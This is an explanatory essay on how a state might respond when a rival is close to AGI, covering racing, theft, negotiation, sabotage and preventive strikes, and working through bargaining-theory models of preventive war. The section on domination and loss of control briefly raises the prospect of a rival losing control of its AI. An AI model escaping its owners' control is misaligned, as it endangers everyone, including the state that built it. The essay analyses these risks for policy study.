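# How states might respond when a rival is about to reach artificial general intelligence first

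## What would a state fear if a rival were about to reach AGI first?

Suppose advisers tell a government that a rival state may have artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a year or two. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of important tasks, and many specialists expect it to give the first state that builds it large military and economic advantages. The government could try to catch up, negotiate, accept the rival's lead, apply pressure, or sabotage or attack the rival's programme. Its choice depends largely on what it thinks would happen to the country if it did nothing. Most writing on the subject has the United States and China in mind, but the reasoning applies to any leader (the state ahead) and any laggard (the state behind).

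### What counts as AGI

Writers agree on the rough idea of AGI but disagree about exactly which systems would qualify. RAND's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* uses the term for systems that match or exceed people at most economically useful cognitive work. (RAND is an American policy research organisation that has produced much of the literature on this question.) In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND adds that AGI must be able to improve itself and create new applications on its own, because those abilities lead enthusiasts to expect explosive growth and new military power soon afterwards. Other definitions are based on economic results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, lists two of these, $100 billion in profits and 10 percent growth in the world economy.

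A system could pass one of these tests years before another. A company might earn $100 billion from software that cannot do original research, and a laboratory might hand most of its research to AI before the wider economy had changed much. Mitre and Predd's *On the Geopolitics of AGI* therefore calls the threshold "unknown, potentially unknowable". *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that AGI may not arrive as a single event or one that anyone can observe. Advisers who say "within a year or two" have therefore had to choose their own definition of AGI, and forecasters also disagree widely about the date.

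Superintelligence means AI that is far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some of the gravest fears about AGI are really fears about superintelligence, and rest on the assumption that AGI would quickly lead to it.

A first-mover advantage is whatever a state gains by reaching AGI before others. Its size and duration may vary. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting advantage drives an all-out race. The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, which Patell and Guest (2026) define in *Demonstrating Restraint* as a state's ability to secure its preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and to keep that position indefinitely. They doubt that AI could confer such an advantage, because the state would have to reduce the harm it expected from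 retaliation to a tolerable level, and several demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once. They add that foreign governments might still be extremely worried.

### Four feared capabilities

Mueller sorts the powers that AGI's advocates attribute to it into four groups, but does not predict that AGI will have any of them.

The most direct threat is offensive military and cyber power that other states could not defend against. Known cyber operations have mostly disappointed people who expected them to decide conflicts. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, attributes this mainly to a shortage of experts, which AI could ease. James Fearon, a political scientist who wrote another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, writes that a state would have a great advantage in conventional war, at least in the short run, if it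 could remove every hostile intrusion from its own networks while shutting down its enemy's command and communications. He does not know whether this is realistic. If each side could instead break into the other's military systems about equally well, the effect might even be mildly calming, because neither could trust its own systems to work in a complicated operation.

Mueller's next group is strategic defence, meaning invulnerability to enemy attack, above all to a large nuclear strike. A state might achieve this by shooting down missiles, but also by finding the other side's launchers before they fired, which would leave fewer missiles to stop. Submarines would be especially hard to counter, because they deter by being difficult to find. In a thought experiment in *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) suppose that by 2030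 AI has made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the old pace. The last of twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines would not yet have made its first deployment, but the science of detection would already be fifty years beyond the level otherwise expected at the end of that submarine's service life. Fearon thinks it unlikely that AGI could make a disarming strike reliable against well-run nuclear forces, but a government might be frightened by a much smaller chance than Fearon would take seriously.

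Explosive economic growth would work more slowly and might matter more. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a modelling study for RAND, starts from the assumption that AI can replace human workers in every task. A country's effective labour is then

H + ηA

where H is human labour, A is the AI labour the country has deployed, and η is the productivity of a unit of AI labour relative to a unit of human labour. A government can do little to raise H quickly. It can raise A as fast as it can install chips and power them, so population stops limiting output. How much growth would follow is a matter of assumptions. In simulations running from 2025 to 2045, RAND researchers found that embracing AI agents, meaning software that carries out tasks by itself, could make an economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. If a rival gained nothing, a difference of that size would roughly double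 the adopter's relative weight in twenty years. That would be a historic shift, though a gradual one, and it would leave the laggard time to respond. The more alarming scenarios assume growth far beyond this.

The last capability on the list is controlling information well enough to manipulate and "reprogram" a rival's political system. Fearon concedes that an AI able to persuade huge majorities to support whatever its owner wanted would be almost impossible to resist, but calls the idea fanciful. Social media has so far made people more divided and less trusting, and Fearon expects AI-driven propaganda to continue this. That would still harm the target country, but it would not make it obedient.

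All four fears depend on a state being able to turn software into usable power. CNAS stresses that this is not automatic, because AGI would have to do specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. New weapons also have to go through engineering, production and training, and AGI might shorten those delays but would not remove them. These obstacles only partly reassure the government in the opening example, because it has to judge how well its rival would cope with them. Mueller also argues that decision-makers' beliefs about AGI will affect stability more than what the technology can really do.

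### How a small lead could grow

A state that is a few months behind might not catch up a few months later, mainly because AI can do AI research. Researchers use a model to write code, design experiments and look for better training methods, which leads to a stronger model that speeds up the next round of research, and so on. *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, two widely read essays that Pruet and colleagues discuss, consider how this process could give a nation with even a small initial lead a decisive advantage.

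Suppose, for illustration, that the leader is six months ahead when its systems become good enough to make its research five times faster. By the time the laggard reaches the same point six months later, the leader has made progress that would have taken thirty months at the old pace. The capability gap has grown fivefold, though the laggard is still six months behind on the calendar because its research now speeds up too. The capability gap matters more if thirty months of progress is enough to produce one of the powers on Mueller's list, since the leader would then hold that power alone for a time and could use it to stop the laggard from following.

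Other forces close gaps. Laggards copy published methods, hire away staff, steal secrets and invest to catch up. In its simplest form the contest looks like this:

dG/dt = (r − d)G

G is the size of the gap, r is the rate at which the leader's advantages produce further advantages, and d is the rate at which copying and catch-up investment reduce the gap. The gap compounds if r is larger than d and shrinks if d is larger, whatever its initial size.

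Sytsma's model is more detailed, with separate gaps for the quality of the technology, how widely it is used and the hardware available to run it, but it produces the same split between convergence and divergence. In the model, a lead can also compound without AI that improves itself. Wide use of AI yields experience and data that improve the next AI model, and the income pays for more chips and data centres. Sytsma calls a lead a "decisive economic advantage" once it reinforces itself in this way, so that the follower's own policies can no longer restore the balance in time to matter. A government cannot use the model to work out which case it is in, because nobody has firm values for the rates involved. The model also assumes that AI systems work reliably and stay under their owners' control.

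### Domination and loss of control

That last assumption separates two fears. A state that is behind may fear that the rival will control its AI and use it to dominate others. It may also fear that the rival will lose control of its AI, which would harm everyone, including the rival. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr describes both as possible fears of a great power that sees the other nearing superintelligence.

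The two fears call for different remedies. Leaders who fear domination would have less to worry about if they trusted the rival or caught up with it. Patell and Guest's proposals address this fear. They look for ways the United States could show that it would not engage in "trampling", their term for using a decisive advantage to end another country's survival as a state.

A rival's good intentions are much less reassuring when the fear is loss of control, because a well-meaning government can still have an accident. Trying to catch up may increase the risk, since it adds a second programme that could fail and gives both sides a reason to hurry. A state with this fear also has reason to worry about its own laboratories, and it shares an interest with its rival in proceeding carefully. CNAS lists large-scale loss of control among the ways Washington or Beijing could lose power because of AGI.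 Leaders may well hold both fears at once, in which case news of a rival's progress would give them reasons both to race and to slow down.

### Preventive and preemptive attack

If a frightened state used force, its attack would most likely be preventive. Mueller defines a preventive attack as one that uses armed force, or related means such as cyberattack, to weaken an adversary before a possible conflict or to remove a threat altogether. The attacker would rather fight now than later, when it expects to be weaker. In a preemptive attack, the attacker believes the other side is about to strike and tries to strike first. Preemptive war may be lawful, but preventive war usually is not.

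Training a powerful model is not an act of war, so an attack on a rival's data centres to keep it from reaching AGI would be preventive. The attacker might call it preemptive, and its leaders could convince themselves of this if they believed the rival would use AGI against them within days of having it. Mueller points out that a state that already had AGI might also attack others to preserve its lead, and a leading state that expected sabotage might strike the saboteur's forces first.

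### The position in December 2026

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to the capabilities index of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

In early autumn 2026, the gap between US and Chinese AI seemed to be closing. In September, Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, credited Chinese developers with getting more out of less computing power. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), a report in the state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record, though such a percentage does not translate readily into months. An undated Tom's Hardware headline, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, gives Mozilla's estimate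 for models that anyone can download.

In November, Washington restricted Chinese companies' access to data centres abroad, while OpenAI and Anthropic did more to block distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. These measures are delaying major Chinese releases, including Z.AI's GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). The Chinese developer Moonshot usually releases major models six months apart, but expects that interval to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind, according to Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026).

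The best Chinese models are therefore probably four to seven months behind, and the gap looks more likely to grow than to shrink. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 1 December 2026) separates what China produces with its own chips, talent and data from what it derives from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. To the extent that China relies on American sources, the gap depends on how fast American companies move and how well they protect their technology. Half a year is a short lead by the standards of weapons programmes, but it would frighten the state that is behind if automated research could multiply it.

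Private companies, not the US government, build the leading American AI systems, but Patell and Guest give reasons why this may not weaken rivals' fear of American state power. Governments buy from companies, and the Pentagon has made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. Foreign observers may also assume closer ties than exist. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human Go players, Chinese military researchers treated the achievement as an extension of American state power. Observers could also make the opposite error. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might doubt Washington's ability to control and use an American company's AGI, and might be content to let the Americans build AGI first and then make better use of the technology themselves.

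## What can the state that is behind do?

In the simplest classification, a state that is behind can acquiesce, reach an agreement with its rival before the rival deploys its AI, or threaten coercive action. A state that acquiesces lets its rival build AGI first, perhaps hoping to make better use of the technology later. This avoids a fight, but the rival alone then decides how safe the AI must be and what to use it for. An agreement could settle both questions beforehand, provided each side could check that the other was keeping its word. Coercion requires nobody's consent, but it could start a war that neither side wanted.

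These headings suit a state that has no chance of building AGI itself. The United States and China both have large AI industries, so whichever is behind can also speed up its own work or steal from the other. Coercion is also a very broad heading, covering both trade sanctions and missile strikes.

Karl Mueller's RAND paper, *Heeding the Risks of Geopolitical Instability in a Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), concentrates on the more violent options. It presents a typology of strategic responses centred on preventive action against a rival's AI programme, and considers both a state that is about to lose the race and a state that has won and faces challengers. Mueller thinks uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, or could discourage leaders from taking great risks while they are unsure how large or near the danger is.

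In his later chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller sorts preventive attacks by target and by means. An attacker might target hardware and its supporting infrastructure, the AI models, or the people who build and finance them. The means include conventional strikes, cyberattack, assassination, coercive threats and psychological warfare. Mueller says the victim's response will depend heavily on how destructive and outrageous the attack was, and on how clearly the victim can identify the attacker.

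Combining the two schemes and adding racing and theft gives eight responses. The table compares them for a case where both the laggard and the leader are large, nuclear-armed states. The times are rough judgements because there is little experience to base them on.

| Response | Aim | Time it needs | Cost to the laggard | Can the laggard hide it? | Can the laggard reverse it? | Leader's likely reply |
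|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race harder | Reach AGI first, or soon after | Weeks to move existing chips to research; years to add chip factories and power | Very high spending; more risk of an accident | Partly; big data centres are visible | Yes, but the money is gone | Speed up; restrict supplies |
| Copy or steal | Close the gap with the leader's own work | Days or weeks with access in place; otherwise months or years | Low unless the leader finds out | Theft, often; copying published work needs no hiding | No; nobody can unlearn a design | Tighten security; limit access |
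| Align with the leader | Share the benefits and gain protection | Months | Loss of autonomy | No | With difficulty, once dependent | Welcome it and set conditions |
| Accept | Avoid a fight and adapt | None | Exposure to whatever the leader does later | It needs no hiding | Yes, until the lead is too great | Carry on; perhaps offer reassurance |
| Negotiate | Win limits, a slower pace or a share | Weeks for a pledge; years for a treaty with inspections | Limits on its own programme | Talks, yes; inspections, no | Yes, by withdrawing | Bargain, stall or demand proof |
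| Coerce | Make the leader stop, slow down or share | Threats, at once; economic pressure, months or years | Lost trade; lost credibility if it was bluffing | Rarely; the leader has to know who wants what | Yes, by lifting the pressure | Resist; find other suppliers; threaten back |
| Sabotage | Delay the leader | Months or years of preparation | Low to carry out; high after exposure | Often, at least at first | No | Harden targets; look for the culprit; retaliate |
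| Strike openly | Destroy or set back the programme | Days or weeks with forces in place | War, possibly nuclear | No | No | Retaliate with force; rebuild |

### Catching up

Governments find racing attractive even when they are ahead. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). A state that is behind could easily take such a proposal as a reason to hurry.

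*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind a race also show why it is dangerous. If superintelligence gave its owner a decisive military advantage, and states put survival first, then a country close to winning would give its rival a strong motive to attack. The paper is about the United States, but the argument applies just as well to a state that is behind and about to overtake its rival. The argument is weaker if superintelligence would bring a smaller advantage, but that would also weaken the case for racing.

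A state that is behind can steal a model, which can be faster than developing one, but it still needs chips to run the model and people who understand it. This strategy also depends on the leader's continued success. Mueller points out that if China were content to let the Americans go first, espionage would presumably be a priority and preventive action might look counterproductive.

### Living with the leader's success

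A state that cannot catch up might ally with the leading state. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls this the "Vassal's Wager" when a middle power does it. The wager succeeds only if the leading state builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it and avoids an extremely destructive war with the other superpower. Even then, the weaker ally would have no recourse against anything the leading state chose to do.

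An essay from the research organisation Forethought, *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, suggests ways for weaker states to keep some leverage. They could secure access to the best AI and build the factories, robots and semiconductors that powerful AI needs. Those with nuclear weapons could maintain forces able to retaliate after a first strike. The same assets would help a great power that had fallen behind. Neither China nor the United States is likely to become the other's client state, so for them aligning with the leader would mostly mean buying access to AI on the leader's terms.

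Acceptance is easier for a government that doubts the worst case. Patell and Guest list three things of which America's adversaries might be unsure: whether AI can confer a decisive strategic advantage at all, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use that advantage to trample them. Suppose, for illustration, that a Chinese planner puts the chance of the first at 50 percent, the chance of the second, given the first, at 50 percent, and the chance of the third, given both, at 20 percent. The combined chance is

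0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05

or 5 percent. If the planner thought that a strike on American data centres carried a higher risk of national destruction than that, waiting would be safer. The sum leaves out lesser harms, such as lost influence or a humiliating settlement over Taiwan, which leaders may think much more likely. It does show why modest reassurance might be enough. If the planner's estimate of hostile American intentions fell from 20 to 10 percent, the overall danger would fall by half.

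Patell and Guest add that adversaries might expect an American advantage to be temporary. They would then need to stay safe only until they caught up or the situation otherwise changed. Meanwhile, a state can make itself harder to hurt by building the sort of resilience that Frelinger and Mueller recommend to the United States.

The state that is behind can try to negotiate, but its prospects depend on why both sides are racing. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence presents a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer mutual restraint but races because it fears that the other will not hold back. Better information about the rival can solve a trust dilemma, but it does little in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by racing whatever the other does.

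The two states may also differ in how much danger they will tolerate. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models separate thresholds at which the leader and the laggard would each pause while the other races on, and compares them across capability gaps. The leader might therefore be willing to stop when the laggard was not, or the reverse. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) suggests that accumulating risks to everyone, such as misuse and misalignment, could create conditions for cooperation.

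### Pressure and force

Coercion works only if the leader believes refusing will prolong the pressure and complying will end it. The laggard must also be able to withhold something the leader needs. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea make products for the AI industry that are hard to replace, and any of them could delay a superpower's programme by cutting off supply, though the superpower would probably develop its own substitutes within several years. Leaders can use the same kind of pressure, as Washington does with its export controls on China.

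Sabotage appeals to a state that wants to delay a rival without going to war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that great powers will use cyberattacks or strikes to stop rivals from racing to superintelligence. They call the resulting deterrence regime Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, examines their argument.

Mueller notes that attacks small enough to conceal or deny may also achieve less, which is the main difficulty for a saboteur. An attack with poor odds of success may still tempt the laggard if it has little to lose by trying. The threat of retaliation in kind might not deter it, because a state that is losing the race could be glad to accept damage to its own weaker AI programme in exchange for damage to the leader's. The leader would have to threaten something worse, and the laggard might doubt that the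 leader would risk a wider war over an unexplained failure in a data centre.

Nobody could mistake an open strike for an accident. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that China or the United States would launch one. Policymakers without concrete evidence of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, an attack might not eliminate the programme, and both countries have nuclear weapons. It is hard to imagine either going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, especially if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly.

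The American programme is also so large and dispersed that, in Mueller's view, a few physical strikes with low casualties would not cripple it. A larger attack is the option most likely to work, but it is also the most likely to bring a nuclear response.

### What goes with what

Racing and negotiating are reasonably compatible. A state that is behind but has a serious programme has something to give up in a deal, and it loses little time if the talks fail. It can also publicly accept the leader's position while secretly continuing to race, though this works only until the leader finds out.

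Negotiation and sabotage work much less well together. Any ambitious agreement would require inspections or exchanges of information, and Mueller warns that transparency tends to make a programme easier to attack. A leader that caught the laggard sabotaging it during talks would have good reason to suspect inspectors of looking for targets. The laggard might delay the leader by a few months but lose the agreement.

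States have sometimes combined sabotage with negotiation and still reached a deal. Iran signed a nuclear agreement in 2015, several years after a cyberattack destroyed a significant share of its centrifuges. But Iran was much weaker than the countries pressing it, while a leading AI power might respond to sabotage by speeding up its development. Threatening sabotage is easier to combine with talks than carrying it out, because the state that is behind can offer to withdraw the threat.

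An intelligence service with access to a rival's laboratory can copy its work or sabotage it, but sabotage puts further copying at risk because it will usually prompt a search for intruders. A state close behind the leader has more to gain from continuing to steal undetected. A state gives up less by turning to sabotage if it lacks the chips to use what it steals.

Racing and sabotage reinforce each other, since delaying the leader helps most when the laggard can use the time to overtake. The leader can work this out too, so if the laggard is visibly accelerating, the leader may blame it for any unexplained failure, even an accidental one.

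### Attacking to keep a monopoly

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) considered three scenarios for preventive war. They judged war unlikely, but more likely to be started by a state trying to preserve its monopoly on AGI than by one trying to prevent a rival from gaining a monopoly.

RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* uses a framework with four variables: the expected shift in the balance of power, how well preventive measures would work, what a state would lose by taking them, and whether its leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. A monopoly on AGI could plausibly change most of these in favour of attack. The state with the monopoly would know what the technology can do, whereas a state that is behind before AGI exists has only forecasts. That state might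 also have better weapons and better protection against retaliation, so it would be more likely to succeed in an attack and would lose less by attacking.

The temptation would last only until challengers could protect themselves. Let L be the time by which the laggard trails the leader in reaching AGI. Let w be the time the leader needs, after reaching AGI, to develop a means of stopping the laggard, and let s be the time the laggard needs, after its own AGI, to develop a defence. The leader's window for an attack is then

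L + s − w

If a state is six months behind and needs another six months to build a defence, a leader that can produce its weapon in six months has six months to use it before the defence is ready. If the weapon takes a year or longer, the leader has no such advantage. A small lead could therefore matter a great deal if AGI produced weapons quickly, but hardly at all if engineering and production took years.

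The window between the great powers is likely to be narrow. Vaynman and Volpe, in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expect them to reach major AI milestones too close together for the first to reshape the international order. Existing weapons may also protect the state that is behind before it has AGI. Fearon argues that AGI would give its owner only limited power to coerce a nuclear state, which could respond to threats to its vital interests by raising the risk of nuclear war. A state with a monopoly on AGI would find it safer to attack challengers that lack nuclear weapons, or to use sabotage and economic pressure against those that have them.

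The leader's option to block followers also affects the laggard's decision before anyone has AGI. Following close behind is a sensible plan if the leader will tolerate a second AGI power, but a laggard that expects the leader to block all followers may conclude that it has to act while it still can.

### Three months, two years and ten years

In this example, a nuclear-armed state with capable AI companies is about six months behind the leader, and only its estimate of when the leader will reach AGI changes.

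| Response | Three months | Two years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race harder | Only by moving existing chips to research | Usable; some new data centres could open in time | Usable; time for chip factories, power plants and training |
| Copy or steal | Only through access already in place | Usable | Usable, though today's secrets will be out of date |
| Align with the leader | Possible, on poor terms | Usable | Usable, but premature |
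| Accept | Usable | Usable | Usable, and easy to reconsider |
| Negotiate | A crisis hotline or short pause at most | A limited agreement with some checks | A full treaty, if leaders feel any urgency |
| Coerce | Threats only | Threats and economic pressure | Mostly economic pressure |
| Sabotage | Only with preparations already in place | Usable | Little lasting effect |
| Strike openly | Possible, with the greatest pressure to act | Possible, but hard to justify while other options remain | Very little to gain |

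When its rival is three months from AGI, the laggard has the fewest options and probably the worst information. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) warns that the perception that a rival is months from AGI could destabilise international relations, because states would act on rumours. AGI is developed in commercial clouds, which outsiders find hard to monitor. Mazarr adds that a state that reached superintelligence before an attack arrived could stop it. That would give the laggard a reason to strike on weak evidence, and the leader a reason to hide its progress and speed up.

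The state that is behind may have more time than it seems. If AGI is three months away and the leader would need another year to turn it into military power, the laggard has fifteen months to act, and several options in the table become feasible again. Advisers could help most at this point by estimating the date of a usable weapon separately from the date of AGI.

A delay has a larger proportional effect the closer the leader is to AGI. If the leader is three months away, a six-month delay would triple its remaining time to nine months and let a laggard six months behind catch up, provided the laggard's own work continued undisturbed. The same delay would add 25 percent to the remaining time of a leader two years away and 5 percent to that of a leader ten years away, which is far less than the uncertainty in any ten-year forecast.

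If the leader is two years from AGI, nearly every response is still available to the laggard, but it has to make some choices early. Sabotage can take months or years to prepare, so a government that wants to be able to use it later must start before it knows whether negotiations will succeed. If the leader discovers the preparations, it may break off the talks. Racing while negotiating is less likely to end the talks, and it leaves the laggard in a better position if they fail.

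If AGI is ten years away, the leader would have ample time to rebuild after an attack. The rivalry might also change in that time. Mueller criticises forecasters who predict breathtaking technological change but assume that hostility between Beijing and Washington will stay the same. The state that is behind can invest in chips, electricity supply, trained people and better intelligence about the leader's programme, all of which would still be useful if AGI came much sooner or later than expected.

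## When does an expected loss of power lead to an attack?

A state that expects to lose power to a rival has a reason to attack while it still can. But the rival would presumably concede a good deal to avoid a war at that moment, so the two should be able to reach a settlement. The bargaining theory of war offers explanations for why they sometimes cannot. The theory predates the debate about AGI, and several writers have built on it to examine whether AGI could lead to war.

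### Why a deal should exist

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) starts from the fact that both sides lose something by fighting, whoever wins. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. Each has an even chance of taking it by force, and each would lose 10 in the fighting, whatever the outcome. War is then worth 40 to each, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than 40, such as an equal one. If one state had an 80 percent chance of winning, war would be worth 70 to it and 10 to the other, and both would prefer any split between 70–30 and 90–10. An unequal balance of power changes the terms, but there is still a deal that both sides prefer to fighting.

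Familiar explanations of war include the lack of a world government, the hope of gain and the fear of a rising power. Each may make war look attractive, but Fearon objects that none of them explains why the states don't simply agree to the outcome they expect from war and avoid the losses of fighting. He finds two explanations that do.

Secrecy can keep rivals from reaching a settlement that would prevent an attack. States know things about their own strength and determination that their rivals do not, and they often have reason to exaggerate or hide them. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan was willing to compromise and might have won a better offer by showing how strong its army was. But Russia would have had no reason to believe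 a mere announcement, and a full explanation could have given away Japan's plan of attack. An AI laboratory has a similar problem, because detailed proof of its lead would show a rival what to steal or sabotage.

The other explanation is that states cannot trust each other to keep to a deal, which could cause a war even if each side knew everything about the other. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) argues that theorists had concentrated too much on secrecy. Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it learned what Hitler wanted, which is hard to explain if ignorance was the main obstacle to a settlement. Similarly, better intelligence about a rival's AI programme could calm a government or convince it that it must act.

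Fearon also accepts that states could, in principle, go to war over something that can't be divided, and a winner-takes-all race to superintelligence might look like such a case. Powell replies that both states would be better off drawing lots, with odds matching their chances of winning a war, than fighting. But the loser would have no reason to honour the result, so this too is a problem of trust.

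### Why the rising state cannot promise restraint

In a race to AGI, the state about to get there first is the rising state. Its rival is the declining state, even if the rival's economy and AI industry are growing. The rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, and the declining state would like to accept. But both know the promise would be worthless once the rising state became dominant, as Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains. No court or stronger power could enforce it. Political scientists call the rising state's inability to bind itself a commitment problem.

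A declining state can attack even when neither side has bad intentions. In Fearon's model, the two states understand each other's motives perfectly, and both want to avoid the losses a war would bring. The declining state attacks because "it fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger, not because it expects an invasion. For a state that is behind in AI, that peace might mean bad terms on trade, technology or disputed territory, which it would then accept because resisting would be worse.

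Fearon's main example is Germany in 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Even if a stronger Russia had never attacked, it could have pushed harder in the Balkans and endangered Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Russia might have wanted to avoid a preventive war by promising restraint, but nobody would have believed the promise, because a stronger Russia would have gained by pushing harder. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders much more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the war by itself.

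The declining state also has a commitment problem. If it could commit to fighting later rather than accepting worse terms, the rising state would have no reason to demand them, and neither state would need to fight now. Nuclear weapons may partly solve this problem. Fearon expects a nuclear-armed state to remain able to resist coercion even after its rival has AGI, so a large gap in AI between nuclear powers may produce a much smaller shift in bargaining power.

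### The condition for an attack

A simple model shows how large the shift in power must be to lead to an attack. Two states divide benefits worth a total of 1 in every period. The discount factor, d, is the value today of a benefit worth 1 in the next period. If d is 0.9, an endless stream of these benefits is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which equals 1/(1 − d), or 10.

The declining state would win a war now with probability p1. From the next period onwards it would win with the lower probability p2. The winner takes all the benefits from then on. War also costs the declining state C, which it pays once and which is measured in periods' worth of benefits. An attack now is therefore worth

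p1/(1 − d) − C

If the declining state waits, the most it can receive in this period is everything, or 1. After that it can expect a share that matches its reduced chances in a war, so waiting is worth at most

1 + d·p2/(1 − d)

The declining state attacks if the first of these amounts is larger. Multiplying both by (1 − d) and rearranging gives

p1 − d·p2 > (1 − d)(1 + C)

A state that expects to lose power is more likely to attack when the expected loss is large relative to the combination of what the rising state can hand over immediately and the cost of fighting.

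If d is 0.9, p1 is 0.5 and C is 0.2, the right side is 0.12, and the declining state attacks when its chances are about to fall below about 0.42. For example, a fall to 0.40 makes the left side 0.14, so the state attacks, but a fall to 0.45 makes it only 0.095, so the state does not.

| What the declining state expects | Cost of war (C) | Value of attacking now | Most it can get by waiting | Outcome |
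|---|---|---|---|---|
| A certain fall to 0.40 | 0.2 | 4.80 | 4.60 | War |
| A certain fall to 0.45 | 0.2 | 4.80 | 5.05 | Peace |
| A 50 percent chance of a fall to 0.40 | 0.2 | 4.80 | 5.05 | Peace |
| A certain fall to zero | 2 | 3.00 | 1.00 | War |
| A certain fall to zero | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Peace |

When the fall to 0.40 is only 50 percent likely, the average outcome is 0.45, so peace holds just as it does for a certain fall to 0.45. In the last row, the declining state expects to lose everything but still gains nothing by attacking, because war is worth 5 − 4 = 1 to it and the rising state can give it that much in the current period alone. If C is 4 or more, no fall in power leads to war.

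"Peace" in this table means only that a peaceful bargain is possible. If the declining state's odds will fall to 0.45, the rising state must give it at least three quarters of this period's benefits to make waiting as good as war. If the rising state offered only half, in line with the current odds, waiting would be worth 4.55 and the declining state would attack. A government whose companies are about to reach AGI might well see no reason to concede anything to its rival, particularly if it sees their lead as a commercial success. Its refusal could then cause a war that a concession would have prevented.

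Powell states the condition more generally. War follows if the rising state's payoff from fighting will grow, from one period to the next, by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side receives what it could get by fighting. Suppose that war costs each side 0.2 and that fighting now is worth 4.8 to each, leaving a surplus of 0.4 out of a total of 10. If the declining state's chance of winning falls to 0.40, fighting in the next period will be worth 5.8 to the rising state, or 5.22 today after discounting. That exceeds its present payoff of 4.8 by 0.42, slightly more than the surplus, so there is war. If the chance falls only to 0.45, the difference is −0.03 and there is peace.

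Powell's margin is narrower because he lets the rising state offer its most generous credible deal, which includes what it saves by not fighting. Fearon assumes a harsher settlement that leaves the weaker state barely willing to keep the peace. In the example with a fall to 0.40, war is worth 4.80, while waiting is worth 4.78 under Powell's assumption and 4.42 under Fearon's. With a fall to 0.45, peace is better under both assumptions.

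### How much the war would cost

A fixed cost has an odd effect in these models. As states become more patient, the total value of the benefits grows without limit while the cost of war stays the same, so even a tiny shift in power can bring war. Powell therefore prefers to assume that war destroys a fixed fraction of the benefits. Call the fraction k and the fall in the declining state's chances D. For very patient states, there will be war if

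D(1 − k) > k

If war destroys a tenth of the benefits, the declining state's chances must fall by more than 11 percentage points. If war destroys a third, they must fall by more than 50 points, which is impossible for a state that starts with an even chance.

C and k are ratios that compare the damage from a war with the value of whatever is in dispute. For most things that states argue about, the damage from a nuclear war would be far more than a third of that value, and on these numbers no shift in power could justify such a war. A government that expects to lose some influence over trade rules, for example, has little at stake compared with the damage. If it expects to lose its independence, the same damage is smaller relative to what is at stake. This is why a decisive strategic advantage matters so much to the argument. Even then, an attack makes sense only if the state has a good chance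 of surviving the war it starts.

Powell describes a separate mechanism in which a state may attack because deterrence is too expensive. It can deter its rival indefinitely, but only through military spending so heavy that removing the threat looks cheaper. In 1953, President Eisenhower worried that the indefinite cost of deterring the Soviet Union might "drive us to war" or into dictatorship. A state that is behind in AI could reason the same way if it faced decades of ruinous spending to keep up.

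### When an attack only buys time

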